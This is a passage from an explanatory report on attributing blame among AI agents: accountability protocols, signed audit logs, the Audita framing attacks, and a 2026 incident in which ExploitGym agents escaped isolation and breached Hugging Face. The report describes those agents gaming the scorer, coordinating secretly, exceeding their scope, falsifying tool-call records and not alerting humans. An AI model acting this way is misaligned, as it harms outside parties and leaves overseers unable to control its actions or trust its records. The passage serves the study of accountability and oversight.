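The method can reliably identify dishonest nodes only if there aren't too many of them. In a group of four, at least two nodes must be dishonest to produce conflicting decisions. If exactly two are, the proof identifies both. If three are, they have enough votes to complete a round by themselves and can withhold the messages that would incriminate them. Sheng and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee to identify any of them. In general, if up to 2t of 3t + 1 nodes are dishonest and they produce conflicting decisions, the proof is guaranteed to identify at least t + 1 of them. With seven nodes, four could therefore be dishonest and the proof might identify only three.

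Small details of the protocol can also make it impossible to tell who is to blame. One version of PBFT replaces some signatures with message authentication codes, which the sender computes with a key that it shares with the receiver. The receiver can trust such a code but cannot use it to prove to others who sent the message, because the receiver could have computed it too. For this version, Sheng and colleagues construct two scenarios that leave the same evidence. With four nodes, one pair is dishonest in the first scenario and the other pair in the second. Any accusation that is correct in one scenario would therefore blame an innocent node in the other.

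Another protocol, HotStuff, has variants that reach agreement equally well but include different information in each vote. An investigator can identify t + 1 culprits if each vote includes the round of the earlier result it relied on, but at most one if it doesn't.

Other researchers have designed agreement protocols specifically for accountability, such as Polygraph, which *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) mentions. According to Sheng and colleagues, Polygraph's communication grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes, so doubling the nodes multiplies the traffic by 16. Sheng and colleagues obtain their own proofs from the signed version of PBFT with little extra communication.

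### Harmful messages that break no rule

These proofs work because the protocol has a fixed rule, such as voting once per round, and a node's own signatures show that it broke the rule. Three reviewers who sign approvals for a fraudulent invoice haven't contradicted themselves, so their signatures prove only that they approved it, which may never have been in dispute.

Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between the letter and the spirit of the law. In their example, a storage network lets each user choose how much space to contribute. If zero is a valid choice, PeerReview can't expose users who take space without giving any. If the network sets a minimum, contributing nothing becomes a provable breach.

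The payment system could similarly require every approval to include a bank-signed confirmation of the account details. R1 could then no longer substitute its own word, and anyone could detect an approval without the confirmation. But a rule like this can't test whether a reviewer used good judgement, and it leaves the system dependent on outside information. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that a faulty weather station could report a light breeze as a gale, and exposing it would take other evidence, such as readings from nearby stations.

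### Audit records for AI agents

An AI agent's record depends mainly on its harness, the code that runs between model calls, carries out tool requests and decides what stays in the agent's memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that current records omit key fields and support attribution poorly.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a record needs for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict. The record must describe the agent's actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, show their context, and include the information needed to check them against a rule. It must also identify the chain of agents and people responsible, and reveal any tampering.

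In one example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft and a person approved a modified version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that leaving out a single required field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. The third verdict protects innocent agents, because a gap in the record doesn't automatically count against them.

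One scale for protection against tampering runs from 0 to 3. Level 0 is an ordinary log that its keeper can change unnoticed. Level 1 prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that outsiders can check.

Level 3 can be fast. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, software that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

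However, the record identifies only the agent that made the call and its session, not the whole chain of agents that passed the task to it. If R1 persuades another agent to act, the best-protected record in this test would name the other agent. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the tools behind their evidence and haven't yet fully audited a deployed system.

### Connecting an agent to its principal

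A chain of responsibility should end at a person or organisation. *Auditable Agents* discusses two relevant earlier proposals. Chan and colleagues (2024) outlined ways to make agents visible to the people overseeing them, such as identifiers that lead back to a responsible principal. South and colleagues (2025) proposed delegation tokens, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may do.

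For example, a company could sign a token authorising the agent with a certain public key to approve invoices of up to $10,000 until Friday. The agent would sign each approval and attach the token, so anyone could trace the approval to the company. An agent would need a second token to use a second name, which would make it harder to distort Shapley scores with false identities.

As Nian and colleagues note, such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. In the server purchase described earlier, the company lowered its agent's spending limit during the negotiation. The old signature would still have been valid, so the seller's agent would have had to check whether the company had withdrawn the token. The token also doesn't record what the agent did with its authority.

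Work has begun on standardising the records themselves. *AUDITA* describes a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft specifies hash-chained audit records for agents and maps them to the logging requirements in the EU's AI Act. But signatures are optional, and each log has a single writer. The draft also doesn't include receipts, so a company that followed it would have no proof that its counterpart had recorded the same exchange. PeerReview provides that proof through signed acknowledgements.

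### A ledger that also assigns blame

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) combines a protected record with automatic attribution. After each step, an agent sends a 40-byte entry containing its reward and hashes of what it observed and did. Servers collect these entries in a Merkle structure and sign the root every 256 steps. The hashes can later confirm that a description of an action is genuine, but they can't reconstruct the action if nobody kept the original.

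The system then looks for causal links by testing whether earlier events help to predict later ones. It gives each path from an agent's action to a harmful event a weight of 0.8 raised to the power of the path's length, then scales the weights so that the agents' shares of the blame add up to 1. Suppose R1 lies to R2, R2 approves the payment, and these are the only two paths. R2 gets more of the blame (56%) than the agent that deceived it (44%), because R2 is one step closer to the harm.

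Alqithami tested the framework in two simulated games, one in which agents share a limited resource and one in which they contribute to a common fund. When the framework detects a harmful pattern, it penalises the agents with the highest scores or restricts their actions. It reduced the rate of rule violations in 96% of 324 combinations of settings, with a median reduction of 11.9%. In one resource-sharing test with ten agents, the rate fell from 52.0% to 41.1%. It returned to 52.0% when Alqithami removed the attribution step, so choosing the right agents to restrict mattered.

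The benefit shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, violations fell by only 1.5%, or by 4.1% when some agents were deliberately disruptive. When 10% of the agents were disruptive, the system's top suspect was correct in 97% of the cases where it produced a score. Alqithami did not test the system against agents that fake causal links, leaving that for future work. The simulations therefore show that the scores can help control misbehaving agents in simple games, but not that they would withstand an attempt to shift the blame.

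### When only the final text survives

People often copy an agent's output into an email or report without its log. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, put the evidence of authorship in the text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it might choose next. Readers can't notice the changes, but they form a statistical pattern over a long enough passage. An auditor who has all the keys measures how well each one fits each part of the text and looks for points where the best-fitting key changes.

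In teams of four to six agents, this method attributed 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent. Two language models that tried to do this without the keys got less than a third right. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from logs in the Who&When benchmark. A judge could then identify the agent at fault in at most 4% of cases, but recovering the names from the patterns raised this to 21 to 25%. With the names intact, the judge identified the agent at fault in 33 to 54% of cases, depending on how it read the log.

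Nian and colleagues assume every agent honestly adds its pattern, and don't consider agents that suppress their own or forge another's. Heavy rewriting also gradually erases the pattern. The auditor needs the same secret keys the agents use, so a dishonest auditor could produce text that appears to come from any of them. A digital signature doesn't have this weakness, but it is lost when someone copies only the words.

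Other researchers hide an agent's identity in its pattern of actions instead of its words. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) studies how to recover the identity from a record of those actions, and notes that it is still unclear how reliably this works when the agent's circumstances keep changing.

### Privacy, stolen keys and private channels

Witnesses can replay a log only if they can read it. A company's purchasing agent might therefore have to show confidential prices to nodes that belong to competitors. PeerReview can substitute a hash for any part of a message that the node's software never examines, but a language model normally processes the whole message. The volume of data is also a burden because both the sender and the receiver store a copy of every message, as *CFT-Forensics* (2023) notes.

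A company could publish only hashes and reveal the originals if a dispute arose. That would limit exposure, but keeping the originals may conflict with privacy laws that require the company to hold as little personal data as possible. *Auditable Agents* also suggests redaction and selective disclosure, but does not establish which of these methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

A signature identifies a key, which may have been stolen. If a thief uses R2's key to approve a payment, the record will be intact and the signature valid, but R2 won't have approved the payment. Alqithami's design replaces the servers' signing keys every 24 hours, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. Forward-secure logs, which *AUDITA* builds on, update the key regularly and destroy the old version, so a thief can't rewrite entries made before the theft. Neither measure shows who used the key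 between the theft and its discovery.

Companies may also refuse to take part. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, observe that organisations running parts of the same system may be competitors and reluctant to share information. A company can partly protect itself by demanding signed receipts and refusing to deal with anyone who won't give them. Combining the resulting records is harder. *Auditable Agents* lists this as an open problem: how several parties could reach a joint verdict when each has only part of the record and nobody is allowed to see all of it.

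Colluding agents can also communicate where nobody keeps a record. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that PeerReview can't detect a message between two faulty nodes if it doesn't affect what the correct nodes see. They think this matters little in practice, because the faulty nodes behave correctly from the outside. That is reasonable for a file server, whose correct behaviour is fully specified, but less reassuring for the payment system, where R1 and R2 could arrange a fraud in private and then submit two approvals that follow every rule.

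Replay may sometimes reveal such an arrangement. If R2's operator has recorded the model, the random seed and all the inputs, an exact replay should produce the same approval. If it produces a refusal, something that influenced R2 may be missing from the record. But an operator who expects this test could invent an input that also leads to approval, then sign and log it at the time of the approval.

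## Can an agent with valid credentials make an innocent one look guilty?

A signed record that nobody can alter stops a dishonest agent from forging another agent's messages. But the dishonest agent can still frame an innocent one by making the harm really depend on something the innocent agent did.

Suppose a clerk agent, C, posts a routine note every morning listing the new invoices. A payment agent, P, secretly works for a fraudster. If P sees C's note, it pays a fraudulent invoice and cites the note as its reason; otherwise it behaves normally. One morning C posts its note and P makes the payment, with valid signatures and a complete log. When an investigator replays the morning without C's note, P doesn't pay. The note is therefore a but-for cause of the fraud, and C's degree of responsibility is 1, the same as P's.

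*AUDITA*, which Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University published in August 2026, calls this a conditioning attack. It is harder to deal with than an agent that behaves well only during an audit, because the replay correctly shows that the fraud would not have happened that morning without C's note.

A second attack, inevitability rigging, makes an innocent agent pivotal by removing another cause. Suppose a fraudulent payment needs approval from two of three reviewers, and the forgery is good enough that all three would normally approve the payment. Each reviewer's degree of responsibility would then be 1/2. But R1 is working with the fraudster and refuses to approve. The payment still goes out because R2 and R3 approve it. Their degrees of responsibility rise to 1, and R1's falls to 0. R1's refusal didn't cause the payment, so an investigator who looks only for causes of the payment will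 miss R1.

Du and Chen set their version in a simulated factory. One agent sends its robot along a permitted route, and another breaks the speed limit. The attacker gives a harmless command instead of sending a second robot down the same corridor, as it normally would. The second robot would have made an accident inevitable, but without it the accident depends on the first agent's choice of route.

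### How Audita reaches a verdict

No record can prevent these attacks, since everything in it is true. Du and Chen's system, Audita, therefore treats causal involvement and culpability as separate findings. It works in six steps:

1. Every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect its author intends. The system rejects commands that cite nothing, and recipients sign for what they receive. At intervals it seals the messages under a Merkle root, a fingerprint that all the parties hold.
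2. Someone defines the harm as a condition that becomes true at a particular moment, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The software follows the citations back from that moment to collect the messages that may have contributed.
3. It discards any message whose effect never reached the harm. If two agents order the same account emptied and the second order fails for lack of funds, the second order drops out here.
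4. It looks for actual causes among the remaining messages, using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and grades them.
5. It replays the episode without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a preset margin.
6. For each agent, it reports separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm.

The grade in step 4 is

ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|)

Here X is a minimal set of messages that, if changed, would have averted the harm, and W is the set of other messages that the test holds at their actual values. An agent receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. An agent can't lower its grade by splitting one command into several messages.

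When all three reviewers approve the payment, each has a grade of 1/2, as before. Suppose the rules require a reviewer to cite the bank's confirmation of the account details, and R3 did so but R2 didn't. Both are involved to the same degree, but only R2 is culpable. In the conditioning attack, C has a grade of 1 but no breach, so Audita clears it. Audita flags an agent as a conduit if it faithfully passed on someone else's instruction.

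### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can replay the episode exactly.
- All influence between agents passes through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals a signing key, although agents may use their own keys maliciously.

When a hosted model can't be replayed exactly, Audita compares many runs with and without the suspected cause and adds an allowance for chance. By Du and Chen's formula, keeping that allowance to 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 880 runs with the suspected cause and 880 without it.

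The first theorem is that an agent that met its duties is never found culpable, whatever other agents with valid keys do. An agent's duties may refer only to its own messages, the messages it should have sent, and the inputs it had, so another agent's accusation never counts as evidence against it. Du and Chen acknowledge that the theorem holds "by careful construction", because they define culpability as breach plus causation and allow only the accused's own conduct to establish breach.

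An innocent agent could still be convicted, or a guilty one cleared. An attacker could hide instructions in a message and trick R2 into breaking a rule. The theorem wouldn't protect R2, because the breach would be real. Only an agent that follows the rules whatever input it receives is fully safe, and language models don't reliably do that. A careless reviewer could also meet its duty by citing the bank's confirmation without considering it.

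The second theorem concerns the framing agents. Each operator can register a reference policy before the incident describing how its agent should behave, or investigators can declare one afterwards if they disclose it. If an agent's departures from its policy raised an innocent agent's involvement, Audita can find a smallest set of departures that, once undone, removes the increase. It reports this set in a certificate that anyone can check by replaying two runs, and grades the framers with the same formula.

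In the three-reviewer example, R1's reference policy would have approved the forged invoice. Replacing R1's refusal with an approval lowers R2's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, so the certificate names R1. But refusing a fraudulent payment doesn't breach any duty, and an honest reviewer that had spotted the forgery would have done the same. Audita would list the refusing reviewer as involved in raising R2's responsibility, whether it was R1 or the honest reviewer, but wouldn't find it culpable. The certificate shows how R2 became pivotal, but it can't show that anyone intended this.

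An attacker might try to use the certificate itself against another innocent agent. In one of Du and Chen's constructions, the attacker drives a robot dangerously fast, and a supervisor properly halts a second robot in response. The delay later puts the second robot in a person's path. The supervisor receives a grade for involvement in the framing because it helped make the second robot's agent pivotal. A further theorem extends the first theorem's protection to this case, and the supervisor is not culpable because the halt broke no rule.

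Destroying evidence doesn't clear a culprit either. If someone deletes R3's approval after the system has sealed the record, the seal still shows that a message from R3 is missing. R1's degree is 1/2 if R3 approved and 1 if R3 didn't, because R1 was then pivotal. Audita reports a range of 1/2 to 1 for R1 and 0 to 1/2 for R3. A reader who presumes innocence can use the lower figures, but R3 remains under suspicion. The theorem doesn't cover messages deleted before sealing.

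The last theorem, the completeness barrier, applies to any auditor, human or machine, that has only the record to work from. If dutiful agents sometimes make honest mistakes, no standard can clear every agent that did its duty and also convict every agent whose wrong output caused the harm. An agent whose honest mistake caused the harm would have to be both cleared and convicted. To catch every wrong output, the auditor would also have to work out the right answer to the agents' task.

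The second part of the proof assumes that a dutiful agent could produce consistent reasoning for any answer, right or wrong, and Du and Chen say that the language models they tested could. A saboteur could therefore deliberately give a wrong answer with consistent reasoning, and its record would look like an honest mistake. Catching the saboteur would take evidence from outside the record, or a stricter duty that some honest agents would fail.

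### Older protections against false accusation

Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, describe an agent A that attacks if agent B sends it the message "go" and otherwise behaves honestly. When B sends the message and A attacks, they cause the harm together. But if the message was private, a judge sees the same evidence as if A had attacked alone, so a lone attacker could falsely claim that B had provoked it.

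They conclude that when dishonest parties can communicate privately, no method can always identify exactly who caused a violation. *Accountability in Security Protocols*, their 2018 preprint, had already reported this result. They get around it by having the judge choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, which here is that A acted alone. With a suitable definition of "simplest", everyone the judge blames did depart from the protocol, but B escapes blame.

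The conditioning attack would not work against this approach. To test whether a party was a cause, Künnemann and colleagues replace its behaviour with what the protocol prescribes, instead of deleting its messages. The clerk C already followed the protocol, so there is nothing to replace and C can't be a cause. The idea that only rule-breakers can be blamed is therefore older than Audita. Audita adds an explanation of how an innocent agent became pivotal, and it can clear an agent without a complete specification of the agent's correct behaviour, which usually doesn't exist for a language model.

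Signed messages also resolve some disputes that were undecidable in the older work. In another example from Künnemann and colleagues, S sends a value to A, and both report it to a trusted party, but their reports differ. Either S sent one value and reported another, or A changed the value to make S look guilty, and the reports alone don't show which. If S had to sign what it sent to A, the signed message would show who was lying.

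In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) gave a general definition of accountability and applied it to contract-signing, voting and auction protocols, one of which they found unusable in practice. Later researchers automated such checks. Tamarin, a program that verifies security protocols, implements a definition from 2019, and *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (2020) extends the method to protocols without a fixed number of parties. These checks use a model in which one adversary controls all the dishonest parties. Künnemann and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to assuming that dishonest parties neither communicate with one another nor make their actions conditional. A protocol that passes may therefore still allow the conditional behaviour that framing relies on, such as attacking if a particular message arrives.

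### Tests on teams of language models

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams that solved school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that had to combine the solvers' answers by a stated rule, and a verifier. They introduced faults and generated three sets of 480 cases. The error below measures how far each method's division of blame was from the correct one, where 0 is a perfect match.

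| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Beating the judge means little here because the judge names only one culprit, and a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of 145 harmful incidents. Joint responsibility was this common partly because the aggregator had a duty that, if carried out, would have prevented most failures. Judges are also a weak baseline on other tests. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it examined, a predictor that didn't check steps against one another could match or beat GPT-4.1 as a judge.

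The comparison with Shapley is closer and less certain. The errors varied between the three sets, with standard deviations of 0.030 for Audita without the answers and 0.042 for Shapley, so a gap of 0.064 is suggestive at best. On the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley was clearly better, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111. Audita did better on Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger lead on Qwen2.5-72B, and Du and Chen say that its advantage grows with model capability. Three models from two families are weak evidence for a trend, particularly as the Llama test had only 25 usable incidents.

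Audita's lead also depends on information about duties that the Shapley method didn't have. Without that information, Audita's error was nearly twice Shapley's. A fairer comparison would give both methods a list of the agents that had breached a duty, but the published results don't include that comparison.

Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because of how Du and Chen define correct blame. Under their definition, a solver that follows its duties and makes an honest mistake isn't culpable, but the version of Audita that sees the answers treats the mistake as a breach. The lower error shows that the version without the answers is closer to that definition, but doesn't show that people would agree with its verdicts.

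### Accidents with known causes

For a larger test, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents. They based its structures on 42 public records, mostly from US safety agencies. The table gives the average error over 300 accidents of each type.

| Accident | Audita | Audita without duties | Judge | Shapley | Removing one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
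| Two commands, either sufficient | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Same record, but one command was locked out | 0 | 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A halt stops one command, and a later one causes harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| A required halt never came | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| A bad order passes down a chain | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The transcripts in the first two rows are identical, but in the second case a lock stopped one of the commands from moving a robot. A judge that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict in both cases. Audita can tell them apart because it checks which effects reached the physical world.

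The benchmark and Audita both determine culpability by calculating each agent's degree of responsibility and then keeping only the agents that breached a duty. Du and Chen wrote the two programs separately, and comparing them exposed a bug in how Audita handled halt commands. The zeros are therefore good evidence that the software implements this definition of culpability, but they can't show that the definition is right.

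The published errors suggest that every method's scores were scaled to the same total, and that the error is the share of blame that fell on the wrong agents. Without this scaling, Shapley could be at a disadvantage, because its scores add up to 1 while degrees of responsibility need not. In the first accident, two speeding agents have degrees of 1/2 each, and two agents that broke no rule have degrees of 1 each. If these are scaled to add up to 1, the rule-abiding agents carry two-thirds of the blame, which matches the published error of 0.667 for Audita without duties. The same calculation gives Shapley's 0.833.

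Scaling removes that disadvantage but also discards the degrees' absolute size, which is what distinguishes them from shares. Two culprits each get half the blame whether their degrees were both 1/2 or both 1. The test therefore can't show that degrees are more informative than shares. If the Shapley method ignored the two rule-abiding agents and rescaled the rest, each speeding agent would get 1/2 and the error would be 0, which suggests how much the duties contribute.

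The link to real accidents is also uneven, since none of the 42 records describes an overdetermined accident and only one involves a chain of delegation. Du and Chen took overdetermination from legal and philosophical writing instead. All the accidents took place in simulation, without physical robots or the agent systems that companies use.

The most useful result for protecting innocent agents depends less on how one measures responsibility. In 300 accidents that no agent caused, Audita never named a culprit. Language-model judges named one every time, in all three formats, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, an agent failed to send a required halt before a worker entered. Judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the silent agent as a candidate. The judges ran on an older open model, so newer models may do better.

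Audita loses its advantage when nobody can replay the episode. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a text-only version of Audita identified the agent at fault in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1% for judges using the same underlying model.

### Attacks on the record and on other agents

Du and Chen tested whether signatures protect against forgery by adding the same forged messages to a signed record and to an unsigned copy. The forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 tests on the unsigned copy, with errors of up to 0.365, but did not change the verdicts from the signed record. In 450 tests where Du and Chen deleted evidence, the reported range always contained the true degree of responsibility, and Audita identified the author of every missing message.

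Du and Chen then ran the conditioning and rigging attacks in 600 incidents. In every one, the innocent agent's involvement rose to 1.0, its culpability stayed at 0, and the certificate named the attacker. Attempts to scapegoat the supervisor failed in all 330 trials. Du and Chen derived these attacks from the theorems, so the results confirm that the software does what the proofs require. Attackers who look for weaknesses in the duties, or trick an innocent agent into a real breach, would be a harder test.

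When agents moved 31% of their coordination from the recorded channel to private communication, Audita could no longer detect 15.7% of the responsibility. This led it to miss culprits, but it never gave any agent too much blame in 1,200 simulated cases. An agent that privately provoked another would benefit from being missed, as B does in Künnemann and colleagues' example.

Large incidents would also be slow to analyse. A query took 0.92 seconds with eight messages that might have contributed to the harm, and 62 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubles with each additional message, so 20 messages would take about an hour, and 30 messages would take about seven weeks.

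Even with a perfect record and unlimited time, the verdict would depend on who wrote the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They recommend that every verdict include the standard used. This shows readers which standard was chosen, but the operators still have to agree on the duties beforehand. Du and Chen have released their code and data, but as of early October 2026 there seems to be no independent replication or published reply.

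## How was blame traced in the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but some found a way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

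All the agents had the same principal, and OpenAI had recorded their actions and chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Investigators of a dispute between companies would rarely have so much evidence. Even so, a detailed account of which agents did what appeared only on 26 August, and parts of it remain uncertain.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

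The connection came from an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

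None of these clues would have been enough alone. An outsider could have hijacked the OpenAI server, and thieves share stolen credentials. But OpenAI could link the storage account to its own test runs, which makes a coincidence or an outside attacker unlikely. Hugging Face had the traces of the break-in and OpenAI had the records of the agents, so the two companies had to compare their records.

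OpenAI had correctly attributed similar activity weeks earlier but misjudged how serious it was. On 27 June, responders to another alert linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using a software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity brought down the store in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

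### Counting the participants

The fullest account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Two METR staff wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, so the two organisations' findings are not independent of each other. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

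The investigators began with OpenAI's copy of the message board, which had about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with two letters that the agents used to mark their messages. Most of the marked entries were fragments of files. Reassembling them yielded about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and METR estimates that a few thousand more remained unclassified.

To find the agents behind them, OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts for the board's address followed by those two letters. It found 1,196 transcripts, which matches the widely reported figure of about 1,200 agents. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

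The figure of 700 attackers comes from a different method, in which the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials. The 700 can therefore include agents that never touched Hugging Face's systems or took part only briefly. METR gives no error rate for this count.

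METR tested whether the transcripts were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action behind each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more, leaving one with no known source. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That slightly overstates the result, because with one miss in 100 the true gap could be nearly 5%, but the transcripts are clearly close to complete.

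OpenAI first supplied an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR tried to trace 15 messages about the attack, it found the source of only three, and a larger check by OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30%. Investigators relying on that set could have named at most 285 of the 700 or so attackers, and could not have told how many were missing.

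### Separating attackers from bystanders

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never came across the message board. Among those that did, about 500 weren't flagged as attackers, in some cases because their runs had ended before the attack began. Agents outside the 700 that were flagged didn't necessarily behave well, since many of them were working together to cheat on the test.

While the attack was spreading, 533 agents were active on the board, and METR found that over 90% of them joined in. Accusing all 533 would therefore be right for most of them but wrong for up to 53. At least one agent called the attack malicious in its reasoning and decided to stay out, but only the transcript distinguishes it from the others.

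Agents chose their own names on the board, and METR was at first unsure whether each name always referred to the same agent. Tracing messages back to transcripts showed that it usually did. One exception came on 13 July, when an agent accidentally posted as another. Soon afterwards, 19 agents published keys and began signing messages, 429 in all. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but they did not show which run held the key. The investigators could find that out because OpenAI had recorded the runs.

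Three agents had prominent enough roles to be called ringleaders, but it is hard to show that the attack depended on any of them. One started the main message board and asked others to look for Hugging Face credentials. Another found working credentials and later found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A third was the first to run commands on those servers, and then assigned work to others. However, agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one. According to OpenAI, an agent had also tested the method for running commands before another agent used it.

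The investigators couldn't run the obvious test, replaying the episode without one of these agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. Instead, they had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how much each message changed the behaviour of the agent that read it. Such ratings can help investigators decide which messages to examine first, but they are not a substitute for a replay.

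### Inferring motive

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR later reached a different conclusion after examining 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It had an AI agent tag every reason that appeared in their transcripts, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
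|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the scorer, the program that graded the test | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The tagging agent labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. METR therefore concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. It acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

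Other evidence supports METR's reading. The agents had already worked out how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer. They didn't just submit it, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they needed to know how the scorer worked more than they needed another answer. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. On either account, they were trying to get an undeserved score, and there is no sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face.

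Many also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Searches of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

These inferences depend on the chains of thought being honest. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions, but apparently assumed that nobody would check their reasoning, and METR found no attempts to falsify it. In this case, an agent's reasoning may be better evidence than its recorded actions, but that might not hold for agents that expect an investigator to read their reasoning.

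### What the record could not settle

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that an agent deliberately falsified. METR found only small and obvious tests, but its first search for deception had missed them. METR can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both accounts could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR read, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The reports also differ on how many working credentials an agent found on 10 July during the attack. METR says two, while OpenAI says 14.

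The message board record may also be unreliable, because agents had gained administrator access to the systems that stored it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy. METR saw no successful attempt to delete or edit messages and thinks it unlikely that agents altered the copy significantly, but METR had no transcripts of the agents that gained this access.

Some records disappeared by accident. Resetting an agent's environment could erase both its recent transcript and its memory of that period, while its messages stayed on the board. METR found an agent puzzling over messages that it had written but didn't remember. If an investigator had asked that agent whether it had sent them, it would have been wrong even if it answered honestly.

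The investigators also had to partly reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened. They estimated these times from moments when an agent had happened to check the time. In tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough for a history of the attack, but they may not show which of two agents made a discovery first.

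GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR didn't notice it lying, but did notice that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Anderson recommends in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that monitors come from a different family of models, which seems just as sensible for investigators.

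### Blame among copies of one model

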